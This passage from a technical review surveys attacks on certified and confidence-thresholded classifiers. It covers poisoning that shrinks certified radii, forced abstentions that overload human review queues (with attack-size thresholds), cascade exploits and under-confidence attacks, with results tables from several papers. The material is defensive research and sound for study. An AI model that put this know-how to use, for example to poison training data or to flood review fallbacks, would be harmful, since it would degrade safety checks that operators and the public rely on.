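| Digit 8 | Gaussian augmentation | 0.25 | 0.896 | 0.325 | 98.9 | 72.0 |
| Digit 8 | Gaussian augmentation | 0.50 | 1.481 | 0.733 | 99.2 | 90.7 |
| Digit 8 | MACER | 0.25 | 0.915 | 0.431 | 99.6 | 79.8 |
| Digit 8 | MACER | 0.50 | 1.484 | 0.685 | 98.6 | 84.4 |
| Digit 8 | SmoothAdv | 0.25 | 0.896 | 0.672 | 99.2 | 93.2 |
| Digit 8 | SmoothAdv | 0.50 | 1.408 | 1.037 | 99.2 | 93.8 |
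| Ships | Gaussian augmentation | 0.25 | 0.521 | 0.059 | 85.8 | 26.8 |
| Ships | Gaussian augmentation | 0.50 | 0.634 | 0.221 | 75.0 | 42.3 |
| Ships | MACER | 0.25 | 0.593 | 0.379 | 83.8 | 72.4 |
| Ships | MACER | 0.50 | 0.759 | 0.521 | 72.9 | 65.2 |
| Ships | SmoothAdv | 0.25 | 0.504 | 0.271 | 78.8 | 55.8 |
| Ships | SmoothAdv | 0.50 | 0.479 | 0.277 | 65.8 | 49.1 |

Mehra and colleagues report a fall of more than 30% in the target class's ACR, which holds for 11 of their 15 combinations, including three at σ = 0.75 on MNIST. In the other four, all on MNIST, the ACR fell by 25% to 27%. Three of these four used SmoothAdv, for which the attack solved only a simplified version of the training problem, so a more exact attack might do better. As a control, the researchers faintly overlaid images from other classes, within the same pixel limits. This barely changed the ACR on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10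 it lowered the ACR much less than the optimised poison did.

The published certified accuracy is the share of images with a radius above zero, but the ACR bounds the share with larger radii. After the attack on Gaussian augmentation at σ = 0.25, the ships had an average radius of 0.059. At most 24% of them had a radius of 0.25 or more, since a larger share would push the average above 0.059. With clean data the share was at least 43%, given that sampling caps every radius at about 0.95 and 14% of the ships had no certificate. At a radius of 0.5, the share was at least 20% with clean data and at most 12% with poisoned data.

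The attack must alter the target class's whole training set, about a tenth of all the training data, while the backdoor attack alters 1%. Mehra and colleagues also tried a 1% budget, but against single images. For each of five test images of birds, they altered the 500 most similar training images by up to 0.06 per pixel. The average certified radius of the five test images fell from 0.63 to 0.26. They did not test whether altering 1% of the data is enough to weaken a whole class.

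The attacker does not need to know the victim's exact set-up. Poison made for any of the three training methods also reduced certified robustness under the other two, and poison made for Gaussian augmentation, the simplest method, was especially effective. Poison made with a 20-layer network (ResNet-20) also worked on versions with 56 and 110 layers. Penalising large weights, a common remedy for poisoning, did not solve the problem. On MNIST at σ = 0.5 with a moderate penalty, the ACR was 1.29 with clean training data and 0.58 with poisoned data. A stronger penalty lowered the ACR with clean data to 0.85.

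A developer with a clean test set would easily notice some of these attacks, such as one that leaves certified accuracy on ships at 27%. A fall from 99% to 94% on one digit is easier to miss, even when the class has lost a quarter of its ACR.

### When a smaller radius becomes an abstention

If a system requires a minimum radius, it abstains whenever poisoning shrinks an input's radius below that minimum. Suppose σ = 0.5 and a clean photograph of a ship has a vote share of 90%, and so a radius of 0.64. Poisoning lowers the share to 70% and the radius to 0.26. If the system requires a radius of 0.5, it now abstains on this photograph every time, although the smoothed classifier still classifies it as a ship by a wide margin.

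A system that uses PREDICT with 1,000 noisy copies and has no minimum radius would still answer at a share of 70%, which is well above the 55% it needs with two classes. At a share of 51%, where the radius is about 0.01, PREDICT abstains more than 99% of the time. If the share falls to 40%, PREDICT almost always returns the wrong class.

Without a minimum radius, an attacker who wants an abstention has to bring the correct class's share of the votes into a narrow band, roughly 41% to 59%, and pushing it lower produces a wrong answer. With a minimum radius, the band extends up to the share that the minimum requires, 84% in this example. Mehra and colleagues count both wrong answers and abstentions as a radius of zero, so their published results don't show how many of the ships that lost their certificates were misclassified and how many led to abstentions.

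Poisoning also makes degradation attacks easier on inputs that still pass the check when unaltered. Suppose the system requires a radius of 0.25. Before poisoning, an attacker has to alter the photograph by at least 0.39 to make the check fail, because the radius shrinks by no more than the size of the change. After poisoning, a change of slightly more than 0.01 may be enough.

### Label guarantees and radius guarantees

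Certified defences against poisoning treat training and prediction as one function J(D, x), which takes a training set D and a test input x and returns a class. The basic guarantee is that J(D′, x) = J(D, x) for every altered training set D′ within some budget. This protects the label but not the radius. The ship in the example keeps its label when its vote share falls from 90% to 70%, so poisoning could make the run-time check fail without violating the guarantee.

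Protecting the radius requires a joint guarantee that J(D′, x′) = J(D, x) for every D′ within the training budget and every x′ within distance ρ of x. Every model the attacker could produce then gives the same answer at every point within that distance.

*RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) provides the label guarantee. The method adds Gaussian noise to the training images many times, trains a model on each noisy training set, and takes a vote among the models. If the leading class wins by enough, no backdoor pattern below a certain size can change the result, where size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes across the whole training set. The test input may contain the trigger, but the guarantee compares training with and without the backdoor on that same input, so it does not cover nearby inputs.

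The budget is also far too small to cover a class-wide attack. A change of 0.03 to each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 pixel values has an ℓ2 length of about 1.7. Across about 4,500 ship images, the total length can reach about 110. Even if 10,000 models all agreed, sampling would limit the certified radius to about 3.2σ (with α = 0.001). Covering this attack would therefore require noise with σ of about 35 on pixel values that run from 0 to 1.

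Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, add noise to the training images and then remove it with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures. This tends to erase small adversarial changes. Their certificate covers only the label of an unaltered test input, and they note that it does not hold when the input carries a trigger. Certification took 10,000 CIFAR-10 models at 15 seconds each, and clean accuracy fell from 92% to 58% as the noise increased. The defence runs PREDICT and CERTIFY on the trained models' votes and can abstain, so poison that splits those votes would leave the input without an answer.

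In practice, denoising once and training a single model was often enough. Denoising cut one attack's success rate on a fine-tuned model from 100% to 0%, while accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. All seven attacks that Hong and colleagues tested aimed to cause wrong labels. Denoising might also weaken the certificate attack, but they did not test this. A developer who wants test-time certificates would also need robust training, since Mehra and colleagues found that ordinary training on clean data gives the ship class an ACR close to zero.

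### Defences that cover the radius

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) lets the designer set four budgets: how many training examples the attacker can alter, how far each image can move, whether labels can change, and how far the test input can move. Formally, it guarantees that the predicted label won't change. But if the test-input budget is above zero, this is a joint guarantee, because the label holds throughout that distance under every permitted poisoning.

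The method trains each of 1,000 or 10,000 models on a small random sample of the data, called a bag, after adding noise to it. It also adds noise to the test input, and the models vote. The certificate rests on f-divergences, which measure how much two probability distributions differ. If a bag contains s altered images, each moved by at most ε_f, and the test input moves by at most ε_te, Gaussian noise of width σ has to hide a total shift of

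√(sε_f² + ε_te²)/σ.

The framework averages the resulting divergence over the possible values of s. Usually s is small because a bag contains few poisoned images. The framework then checks whether a shift as large as the average divergence could let the runner-up class overtake the leading one.

On MNIST restricted to the digits 1 and 7, the method kept over 45% certified accuracy when the attacker could alter 2% of the training images and also the test image, each by an ℓ2 distance of up to 1. For the certified test digits, no permitted poisoning can make the smoothed classifier's true radius smaller than 1. In the same comparison, RAB's certified accuracy fell to zero once more than 0.5% of the training images were poisoned.

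Even a system with a joint guarantee may abstain. The certifier works from the training data it receives, which an attacker may already have poisoned, and it abstains if the votes are too close. In the simplest case, bags without noise, Rose and Oprea show that the leader's margin over the runner-up must exceed 2m, where m is the probability that a bag contains a poisoned example. With 30 images per bag and 1% of the data poisoned, m is about 26%, so the margin must exceed 52 percentage points. Suppose the margin with clean data is 60 points. Poisoning can't change the label, but it could cut the margin to 8 points. A system that demands the same certificate on the poisoned data would then abstain. Guaranteeing an answer would take a clean margin of more than 4m, or 104 points, which is impossible. This is the 2ε rule applied to changes in the training set instead of the input.

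Bagging also depends on poison being rare. If a tenth of the data is poisoned, as in the class-wide attack, m stays below one half only for bags of six images or fewer. Noise helps if each poisoned image is changed only slightly. On MNIST, most of that benefit was gone at an ℓ2 distance of 2, and changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an ℓ2 length of 2.8.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2026) proves a joint guarantee with tools from differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect a result. In one version, the developer splits the training data into separate buckets, trains one model on each, and adds noise only to the test input. The developer can train these models once and reuse them for every input. But the guarantee weakens as more buckets are poisoned, and several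 thousand altered ships would probably reach all of them.

*FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) uses the budget that best matches the certificate attack. The attacker can make a small change to every pixel of every training image and to the test input. FullCert replaces each pixel value with a range and carries the ranges through all of training, so every weight also becomes a range. These ranges contain every model the attacker could have produced. If all of those models give the correct class for all permitted versions of the test input, the certificate holds with certainty. A system can run this check on live inputs.

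The method overestimates how much an attack could change the weights. Each training step subtracts a range of possible gradients from a range of possible weights, which adds the widths of the two ranges. The weight ranges therefore never narrow during training, and they include weights that no real attack could produce. Lorenz and colleagues demonstrate the method on two datasets and accept that it will sometimes fail to certify inputs that are truly robust, so a run-time system would abstain on some inputs even if nobody had tampered with the data.

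## What does a system lose when its fallback is triggered deliberately?

The harm from a forced abstention depends on what handles the input next. Lorenz and colleagues divide fallbacks into two groups. Some, such as a simpler model or hand-written rules, keep the system answering but lower the quality of its answers. Others preserve quality but either use more resources, as a slower certifier or a human reviewer does, or give no answer at all, as when a login system refuses access or a car stops.

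### The cost of each abstention

For a fallback that keeps answering, the average usefulness of the whole system is

u_total = (1 − a)u_model + a·u_fallback,

where a is the abstention rate, u_model is the average usefulness of the model's answers and u_fallback is that of the fallback's answers. Suppose usefulness means accuracy, the model is right on 98% of the inputs it answers, and the fallback is right on 80% of the rest. The system is then right 97.3% of the time at an abstention rate of 4%, and 89% of the time at a rate of 50%. Each extra percentage point of abstention costs 0.18 points of accuracy.

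The formula treats the two averages as fixed, but they depend on which inputs cause abstentions. Natural abstentions tend to occur on difficult inputs, many of which the model would have misclassified. An attacker can also force abstentions on easy inputs that the model would have classified correctly. To predict the damage, a developer therefore needs to know the fallback's accuracy on ordinary inputs as well as on those the classifier usually declines.

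For a fallback that uses more resources, the average cost per input is

c_total = c_model + a·c_fallback.

The system incurs c_model on every input because the model has to run before the system can decide whether to abstain. Lorenz and colleagues estimate that a person takes at least a few seconds to classify an input that a model handles in a few milliseconds, roughly a thousand times as long. If the model takes 1 unit of time and a human review takes 1,000, the average time per input is 41 units at an abstention rate of 4%, and reviews account for 40 of them. At a rate of 50%, the average is 501 units.

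### Overloading a review queue

Real fallbacks have limited capacity, which the cost formula does not account for. For example, a system might receive 10,000 inputs a day, naturally abstain on 4% of them, and send those 400 cases to reviewers who can handle 500 a day. If an attacker makes the system abstain on 1,000 of the 10,000 inputs, the other 9,000 still produce 360 natural abstentions. The reviewers then receive 1,360 cases and leave 860 waiting.

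The delay continues after the attack ends. On a normal day the reviewers can handle only 100 extra cases, so they need almost nine days to clear the backlog from one day of attack. Five days of attack would leave 4,300 cases, which would take 43 days to clear.

| Attacked inputs per day | Cases sent to reviewers | Growth in backlog per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 0 |
| 105 | 501 | 1 |
| 500 | 880 | 380 |
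| 1,000 | 1,360 | 860 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,500 |

A much smaller attack is enough to start a backlog. Let n be the natural abstention rate, k the share of traffic that the reviewers can handle, and s the share that the attacker alters. If every altered input causes an abstention, the total rate is s + (1 − s)n, which exceeds k when

s > (k − n)/(1 − n).

In the example, this threshold is 0.01/0.96, or about 1.04% of the traffic. If each altered input causes an abstention only with probability q, the denominator becomes q − n. In the backdoor experiments on handwritten digits, poisoned networks trained with CROWN-IBP abstained on 66% of triggered images at ε = 0.02. At that success rate, the attacker would have to alter about 161 inputs a day instead of 105.

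Past data would give the operator little warning of an attack, in which abstentions are not independent of one another because one person causes them all on purpose. If natural abstentions are independent, the daily number has a standard deviation of about 20 and exceeds 500 on fewer than one day in a million, so a capacity of 500 looks generous from that data.

Lorenz and colleagues conclude that a fallback must be able to handle the system's full load. In this example, that would require twenty times as many reviewers, enough to check every input by hand, and most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. An operator who could keep attackers to 10% of the traffic, for instance by limiting submissions from each account, would need capacity for only 1,360 cases. A proven limit on how many abstentions an attacker can force would also allow a smaller fallback.

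Reviewers might instead clear the queue by working faster. To finish 1,360 cases in the time they normally spend on 500, they would have to cut the time per case by 63%. If they made more mistakes as a result, u_fallback would fall as a increased, and the loss would be greater than the linear formula predicts. In the worst case, they would approve cases without examining them. No study of certified classifiers appears to have measured this effect, and Lorenz and colleagues treat human review only as an added cost.

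### Two hypothetical attacks

Lorenz and colleagues illustrate the danger with two hypothetical scenarios. In the first, a carmaker buys its traffic sign recognition from a supplier, and an attacker in the supply chain plants a backdoor in the model that is triggered by an inconspicuous sticker. When a car comes to a sign with the sticker, the certifier fails and the car asks its driver to take over, which disables the self-driving feature wherever the attacker has put stickers.

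If each car has its own driver, a sudden handover would interrupt the driver and could endanger the people nearby or in the car, but no queue would build up. In a fleet without drivers, the cars would have to share a limited number of remote operators, and stickers on a few busy roads could overload them.

The limited accuracy of current certifiers makes this scenario less realistic. In the traffic sign experiments by Lorenz and colleagues, even the easiest network to certify failed the check on 17% of unattacked signs at the smaller of the two radii tested. A car that used it would hand over control at about one sign in six, which few drivers would accept.

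In the second scenario, an app store scans every new app and update for malware. The store trains its classifier on public malware collections, which an attacker has poisoned, and manually reviews any app whose classification it cannot certify. The trigger is a harmless-looking piece of code. The attacker can submit apps that contain it, or add it to a software library that many other developers use. The reviewers then suddenly get more cases, and the store cannot release updates on time.

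The library is the more dangerous route because honest developers submit the apps. A limit on submissions per account would not stop them, and the attacker would not have to create thousands of apps. However, Lorenz and colleagues tested their backdoors only on images, so their experiments do not show whether a similar trigger would work in program code, or what kind of change to an app a useful certificate would cover.

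### Real overloads and simulated attacks

There appears to be no documented case of an attacker disabling a certified classifier in this way. The closest real event was an accident that, as far as is known, did not involve a certifier. In December 2025, a power outage switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco, where Waymo operates robotaxis. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. Their requests spiked and created a backlog, and the delayed responses added to the congestion.

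Such requests are manageable when they are rare and unrelated, but the outage caused many at once, as an attacker might try to do. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. According to a commentary from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, some robotaxis were blocking others. Operators may therefore have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote assistance system handles each car separately. In that case, doubling the number of operators might not halve the delay.

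Researchers have also deliberately made driving software stop, though only in simulation and with recorded sensor data. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) searched for harmless objects that make planning software needlessly cautious. This software decides when a car should drive, stop or change lanes. They tested three planners from the open-source systems Apollo and Autoware and found nine flaws, seven of which could make the car stop permanently. In one demonstration, cardboard boxes entirely off the road stopped a car even though the road was empty.

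One of the flaws comes from a safety margin. Apollo's planner keeps the car at least 0.4 metres from any stationary object at the side of the road. If boxes sit just outside both edges of a lane, the planner treats the lane as 0.8 metres narrower than it is. The car is 2.11 metres wide, so the planner would consider any lane narrower than 2.91 metres blocked. The experiment shows that an attacker can exploit a cautious fallback without touching the software, but it doesn't test the attacks on certified classifiers, because the planner follows programmed rules and uses no certifier.

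Stopping can also be dangerous. Wan and colleagues note that an attacker could cause emergency braking on a motorway exit or block the road outside a fire station. They also describe a real Waymo car that got stuck near traffic cones. Remote operators intervened twice and made the problem worse, and a roadside team resolved it after a delay of more than ten minutes.

### When the fallback gives a wrong answer

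A fallback that still gives an answer when the classifier abstains may let an attacker turn an abstention into a wrong answer. The simplest case is a fixed default. If a malware scanner lets files through whenever its classifier abstains, an attacker only needs to force an abstention to get a malicious file through. If the scanner blocks those files instead, an attacker can force abstentions to block legitimate software.

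A second certified model can also be unsafe as a fallback. In *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied cascades, which run several models in a fixed order and return the first certified answer. If no model certifies its answer, the cascade returns the last model's answer anyway. Earlier work counted a cascade's answer as certified whenever one of its models certified it. Mangal and colleagues proved that this is wrong, even if every individual certificate is correct.

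For example, suppose the inputs are real numbers, ε = 1, and the correct class is A. The first model returns A for every positive number. The second model is less accurate and returns B for every number below 2.

1. The clean input is 1.5. Every number within 1 of it is positive, so the first model certifies A, and the system returns A.
2. The attacker moves the input to 0.8. The first model still chooses A, but some numbers within 1 of the input are negative, so its certificate fails.
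3. The system consults the second model, which returns B for every number from −0.2 to 1.8. It certifies B, and the system returns B.

Each certificate holds for the model that issued it. But the system's answer changed after the input moved by only 0.7, because the attacker changed which model answered. The guarantee that changes smaller than ε don't affect a certified answer applies to a single classifier and does not automatically extend to a classifier with a fallback.

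Mangal and colleagues built an attack that exploits this weakness and tested it on published cascades of two to seven models. The table shows some of their results as percentages of the test set. The last column is the share of images the cascade still classified correctly under attack.

| Images | Distance | ε | Best single model: certified accuracy | Cascade: claimed certified accuracy | Cascade: accuracy under attack |
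|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞ | 0.1 | 95.5 | 96.3 | 11.2 |
| MNIST | ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 9.7 |
| MNIST | ℓ2 | 1.58 | 44.0 | 74.5 | 35.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 2/255 | 52.7 | 64.9 | 58.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 36/255 | 50.3 | 58.7 | 57.2 |

In the first row, adding fallback models raised the claimed figure by less than one percentage point, but the attack reduced accuracy to 11%. The effect on CIFAR-10 was much smaller. Only seven of the 15 cascades, all on MNIST, had lower accuracy under attack than the certified accuracy of their best single model, although Mangal and colleagues write that this almost always happens. A stronger attack might lower accuracy for the other eight.

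The attack can succeed without forcing a certification failure, by making the first model certify a wrong answer that it could not certify on the clean input. The published results do not separate these successes from those that began with a forced failure.

Mangal and colleagues propose voting as a safer way to combine the models. The system certifies the leading class only if that class has more certified votes than any rival's certified votes plus all the uncertified votes. If three equally weighted models all certify the same class, one certificate can fail without affecting the result. If two fail, the system has no certificate and must abstain or use another fallback. Voting prevents the false guarantee, but an attacker can still cause abstentions. Mangal and colleagues also found it difficult to improve certified accuracy this way on realistic data.

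### Chains of increasingly costly verifiers

A system can avoid the problem with cascades by keeping one model and changing only the verifier, which is another name for a certifier. Every certificate then applies to the same model. Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, describe a chain that tries a cheap verifier first and runs a more precise, expensive one only if the cheap one fails. With two verifiers, the average time per input is

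T₁ + (1 − r)T₂,

where T₁ and T₂ are the average times of the cheap and expensive verifiers, and r is the share of inputs that the cheap one certifies. This is the cost formula again, with an abstention rate of 1 − r for the cheap verifier.

The chain was tested on small networks trained on MNIST. The fast verifier uses linear bounds, and the slow one uses semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation that usually gives tighter bounds. The table shows the results for one of the networks.

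| Radius ε | Certified by cheap verifier | Expensive verifier alone, minutes per input | Chain, minutes per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 42% | 329 | 191 |
| 0.15 | 14% | 318 | 274 |
| 0.20 | 14% | 296 | 254 |
| 0.25 | 14% | 156 | 134 |

The chain's average runtime rises by 43% between ε = 0.10 and ε = 0.15, then falls. Maleki and colleagues explain that more inputs are borderline at intermediate radii, so the fast verifier fails and the slow one must run. At ε = 0.25, many inputs are clearly not robust, and the slow verifier stops as soon as it fails to rule out one wrong class. With T₁ set to zero, the formula matches the chain's times almost exactly, so these times appear to be calculated from the slow verifier's times rather than measured separately.

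These were ordinary test images, and ε is the radius of the check, not the size of an attack. But the formula shows how much an attacker could slow the chain by making inputs borderline. If the fast verifier failed on every input at ε = 0.10, the average time would rise from 191 minutes to about 329, assuming that the slow verifier took its usual time. On a second network, trained to suit the fast verifier, that verifier certified 82% of the images and the chain averaged 59 minutes. The same attack would make the chain take more than five times as long. An attack can therefore cause a greater slowdown in a chain that saves more time on ordinary inputs.

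Adding intermediate steps can make verification slower. Maleki and colleagues also tested a chain that splits the slow verifier into a series of increasingly precise steps. At ε = 0.25 on the first network, this chain averaged 177 minutes per input, compared with 156 for the slow verifier alone, because the time spent on each failed step adds to the total.

These verifiers are too slow to check live inputs, but the same arithmetic applies to a chain that takes milliseconds. Under attack, a system with a deadline might have to stop the chain early and abstain, much as adaptive smoothing does when it reaches its sampling limit.

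### What rules ask of a fallback

Regulators expect developers to plan for failures, but the main AI rules do not specify how much load a fallback must carry. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act lists backup and fail-safe plans as one way to make a high-risk system robust, and it requires measures against data poisoning and adversarial examples where appropriate. It does not set a maximum abstention rate or a minimum fallback capacity.

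Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, find a similar gap in the AI Act, NIST's risk management framework and the Council of Europe's convention on AI. None of them gives a number for acceptable risk or a technical method for checking that a system meets one. Aviation standards do set such limits. For a critical function such as flight control, the permitted probability of failure is one in a billion per hour of operation.

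Some rules for self-driving vehicles address the consequences of a stop more directly. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas is introducing requirements for licensing and emergency response plans after robotaxis blocked first responders.

Levy and Perl propose that regulators set an acceptable failure probability for each use, and that developers use statistical tests to show that their systems meet it. Their recommended tests measure how often random changes to an input cause an error and explicitly exclude deliberate attacks. Even if a regulator applied the same approach to abstentions, a fallback sized from the results would have enough capacity only for the abstentions that occur without an attack.

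## Are classifiers that abstain on low confidence open to the same attacks?

Many classifiers abstain when a confidence score falls below a threshold, without running a certifier. This is called selective classification. The score is usually the probability the network assigns to its top class, so a system with a 90% threshold answers at 97% and abstains at 70%. The score gives no guarantee about nearby inputs, and a network can be highly confident about an adversarial example. An attacker can still force abstentions, but does so by lowering the score instead of making certification fail.

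### What the attacker has to change

A certificate check fails when the input is too close to another class, or when the certifier's bounds are too loose to prove that it isn't. Confidence checks instead fail whenever the score drops below the threshold, regardless of how close the input is to a decision boundary.

Suppose a classifier returns A for positive numbers and B for negative ones, and its confidence in A at the number x is 1/(1 + e^(−kx)), where k sets how steeply the score rises. If it abstains when its confidence in its answer is below 90%, it abstains within about 2.2/k of the boundary. If it instead abstains when a certificate check with ε = 1 fails, it abstains within 1 of the boundary for any k.

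| | Confidence, k = 1 | Confidence, k = 20 | Certificate, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains within | 2.2 | 0.11 | 1 |
| Clean input at 1.5 | Abstention | Correct answer | Correct answer |
| Same input moved to 0.5 | Abstention | Correct answer | Abstention |
| Input at 0.5 moved to −0.5 | Abstention | Wrong answer | Abstention |

The steep score resists forced abstention but lets a wrong answer through with over 99.9% confidence. The gentle score blocks the wrong answer but also makes the classifier abstain on many clean inputs.

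A complete certifier also guarantees against forced abstention, because a clean input that is robust at 2ε always passes the check. A confidence threshold has no such guarantee without a proven bound on how fast the score can change. Randomized smoothing provides that bound. Requiring a radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.5 is the same as requiring a vote share of 84%, so a smoothing certificate is itself a confidence threshold on a score whose rate of change is bounded. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) uses similar bounds from Kumar and colleagues to protect individual customers' confidence scores.

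If an ordinary network abstains whenever its confidence is below a threshold set above 50%, an attacker can force an abstention with a smaller change to the input than a wrong answer requires, as with PREDICT. The top two classes tie at the point where the label switches, so neither can have a probability above one half there. The network therefore abstains before the change is large enough to produce a wrong answer.

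### Under-confidence attacks

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack that changes a classifier's confidence without changing any predicted label, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would not notice it. The attack moves an image a small step in the direction that changes confidence fastest, and retries with a smaller step if the label changes. It lowers confidence on correctly classified images, which causes needless abstentions, and raises it on misclassified ones, which lets wrong answers past the threshold. In the strongest version tested on ImageNet, about 20% of one network's most confident predictions were wrong.

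This attack needs to know which predictions are correct. An attacker who only wants abstentions can lower confidence on everything. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) calls this an under-confidence attack and notes that it would lead people or programs to disregard the system's outputs. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, gave it a simple form:

minimise p_k(x′) − max over j ≠ k of p_j(x′), while k remains the predicted class.

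Here p_k is the network's probability for its original answer k, and x′ is the altered input. When the difference reaches zero, the top two classes are tied. Obadinma and colleagues ran the attack both with full access to the network and with only the ability to query it, and found it highly effective.

Compression scaling, one of the defences Obadinma and colleagues propose, moves low confidence scores into a higher, narrower range. If the order of the scores stays the same, this has the same effect as lowering the threshold. Correct answers on attacked inputs pass again, but so do some wrong answers. Obadinma and colleagues conclude that the defences they tested still have significant limitations.

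It also seems easier for an attacker to raise a model's uncertainty than to lower it. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) reports that making a model uncertain about familiar images was easier than making it confident about unfamiliar ones.

Attackers can overload a review queue by lowering a classifier's confidence, just as they can by making certificates fail. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, studied graph neural networks, which classify items such as bank accounts partly by their connections. In a hypothetical example, a fraudster links an account to both honest and fraudulent users, and its fraud score falls from 99% to 60%. The label is still "fraud", but the score is too low for automatic action, so a person has to review the case. Birur, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *JevBreak*, found a similar effect in models that choose from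 a fixed list of answers. Attacks that failed to produce the intended wrong answer often still lowered confidence enough to trigger a review.

*RedHerring Attack* (2025) targets a separate program that detects attacks on a text classifier. The attack sets off this detector while the classifier keeps giving correct answers. Human moderators then lose time checking the alarms and may stop trusting them.

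### Does adversarial training help?

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* that existing defences against attacks that cause wrong answers also limit under-confidence attacks. With two classes, a classifier is most uncertain at the decision boundary, where each class has a probability of 50%. Adversarial training makes the boundary harder to reach with a small change to the input, so it should also limit how uncertain an attacker can make the model.

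The same argument shows that adversarial training lowers confidence on clean inputs. Suppose the true probability of class A is z, and an attacker can shift the model's probability by β. Ledda and colleagues show that the training loss is then lowest when the model gives A a probability of

z − β(2z − 1).

With z = 0.95 and β = 0.2, the adversarially trained model's confidence is 0.77, whereas ideal ordinary training would give 0.95. At a 90% threshold, the adversarially trained model would abstain on this input even without an attack.

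To test the argument, Ledda and colleagues attacked 23 adversarially trained models, 15 for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet, using 8,000 images from each dataset. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has an equal share. For each image, they ran one attack to raise the entropy and another to lower it. They call the difference between the two resulting entropies the uncertainty span. The table shows the models with the smallest and largest spans on each dataset, plus two others. It leaves out one CIFAR-10 model whose result they mark as unreliable. The confidence shortfall is how far average confidence falls below accuracy, in percentage points.

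| Images | Network | Clean accuracy | Mean span | Shortfall, clean | Shortfall, under-confidence attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 85.7% | 0.335 | 39 | 44 |
| CIFAR-10 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.3% | 0.368 | 27 | 34 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 87.0% | 0.821 | 9 | 22 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 93.7% | 0.920 | 15 | 33 |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-L | 78.0% | 1.348 | 16 | 24 |
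| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 62.6% | 2.272 | 6 | 20 |

Entropy can be at most about 2.30 on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 6.91 on ImageNet, which has 1,000. An attacker could therefore move a model's entropy, on average, by 15% to 40% of that maximum on CIFAR-10 and 20% to 33% on ImageNet.

A model with a small span can still abstain often. The ResNet-18 has the smallest span in the table, but its average confidence on clean images is only about 47%. With a 90% threshold, it would abstain on at least about half of them. The attack adds little uncertainty partly because the model's confidence is already low.

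The CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 is more confident on clean images but also easier to disrupt. In this model and three others, the under-confidence attack left some images with an entropy near 0.1 and raised others to around 1.6. A system with a threshold between those values would answer on the first group and abstain on the second.

These results only partly support the argument. All 23 models were adversarially trained, so the experiment doesn't compare them with ordinary networks. Ledda and colleagues found only a slight correlation between accuracy under attack and a small span. Their theory covers two classes and assumes that training reaches an ideal equilibrium. They also measured entropy and calibration, not how often a system would abstain.

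Adversarial training at ε also leaves the gap that the 2ε rule describes, because an attacker can still push some correctly classified inputs almost to the decision boundary, where confidence is low.

### Evidential adversarial training

A useful confidence score ranks wrong answers below correct ones. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt found in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) that adversarial training can improve accuracy under attack while making this ranking worse. In July 2026 they proposed evidential adversarial training (EV-AT), which trains the confidence score as well as the label.

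The network produces a non-negative amount of evidence for each class. Adding 1 to the evidence for class c gives α_c, and the probability of that class is α_c divided by the sum of all the α values. With three classes, evidence of 8, 0 and 0 gives probabilities of 82%, 9% and 9%. With no evidence, each class gets 33%. The system abstains when the entropy of these probabilities is above a threshold.

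Evidence alone does not make the score robust. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) tested earlier models that also use a Dirichlet distribution and found that their certainty did not reliably indicate a correct answer under attack. EV-AT therefore adds an attack to training. The attack searches for the small change to an image that most alters the logarithms of the α values, and the training loss penalises that alteration. Without this penalty, average accuracy in one test fell from 71.5% to 20.1%.

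If no log α_c changes by more than ρ, each class probability changes by a factor of at most e^(2ρ). With ρ = 0.05, for example, a probability of 95% cannot fall below about 86%. But EV-AT provides no certificate, because training only encourages a small ρ and there is no proven limit on it.

The next table compares EV-AT with other adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10. The figures are averages over clean and attacked images and over four ways of varying the training images. AUGRC combines a system's wrong answers across all possible thresholds, and lower is better.

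| Training method | Accuracy | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training (AT) | 68.05% | 7.85 |
| AT-AWP | 68.07% | 8.02 |
| IKL-AT | 69.90% | 8.00 |
| TRADES-AWP | 70.29% | 7.68 |
| EV-AT | 71.84% | 6.52 |

IKL-AT is more accurate than standard adversarial training but has a worse AUGRC, while EV-AT improves both. In one set of tests, Sournac and colleagues allowed at most 5% of answers to be wrong. Under attack, three of the earlier methods could then answer on only 18% to 26% of the images, and EV-AT answered on substantially more.

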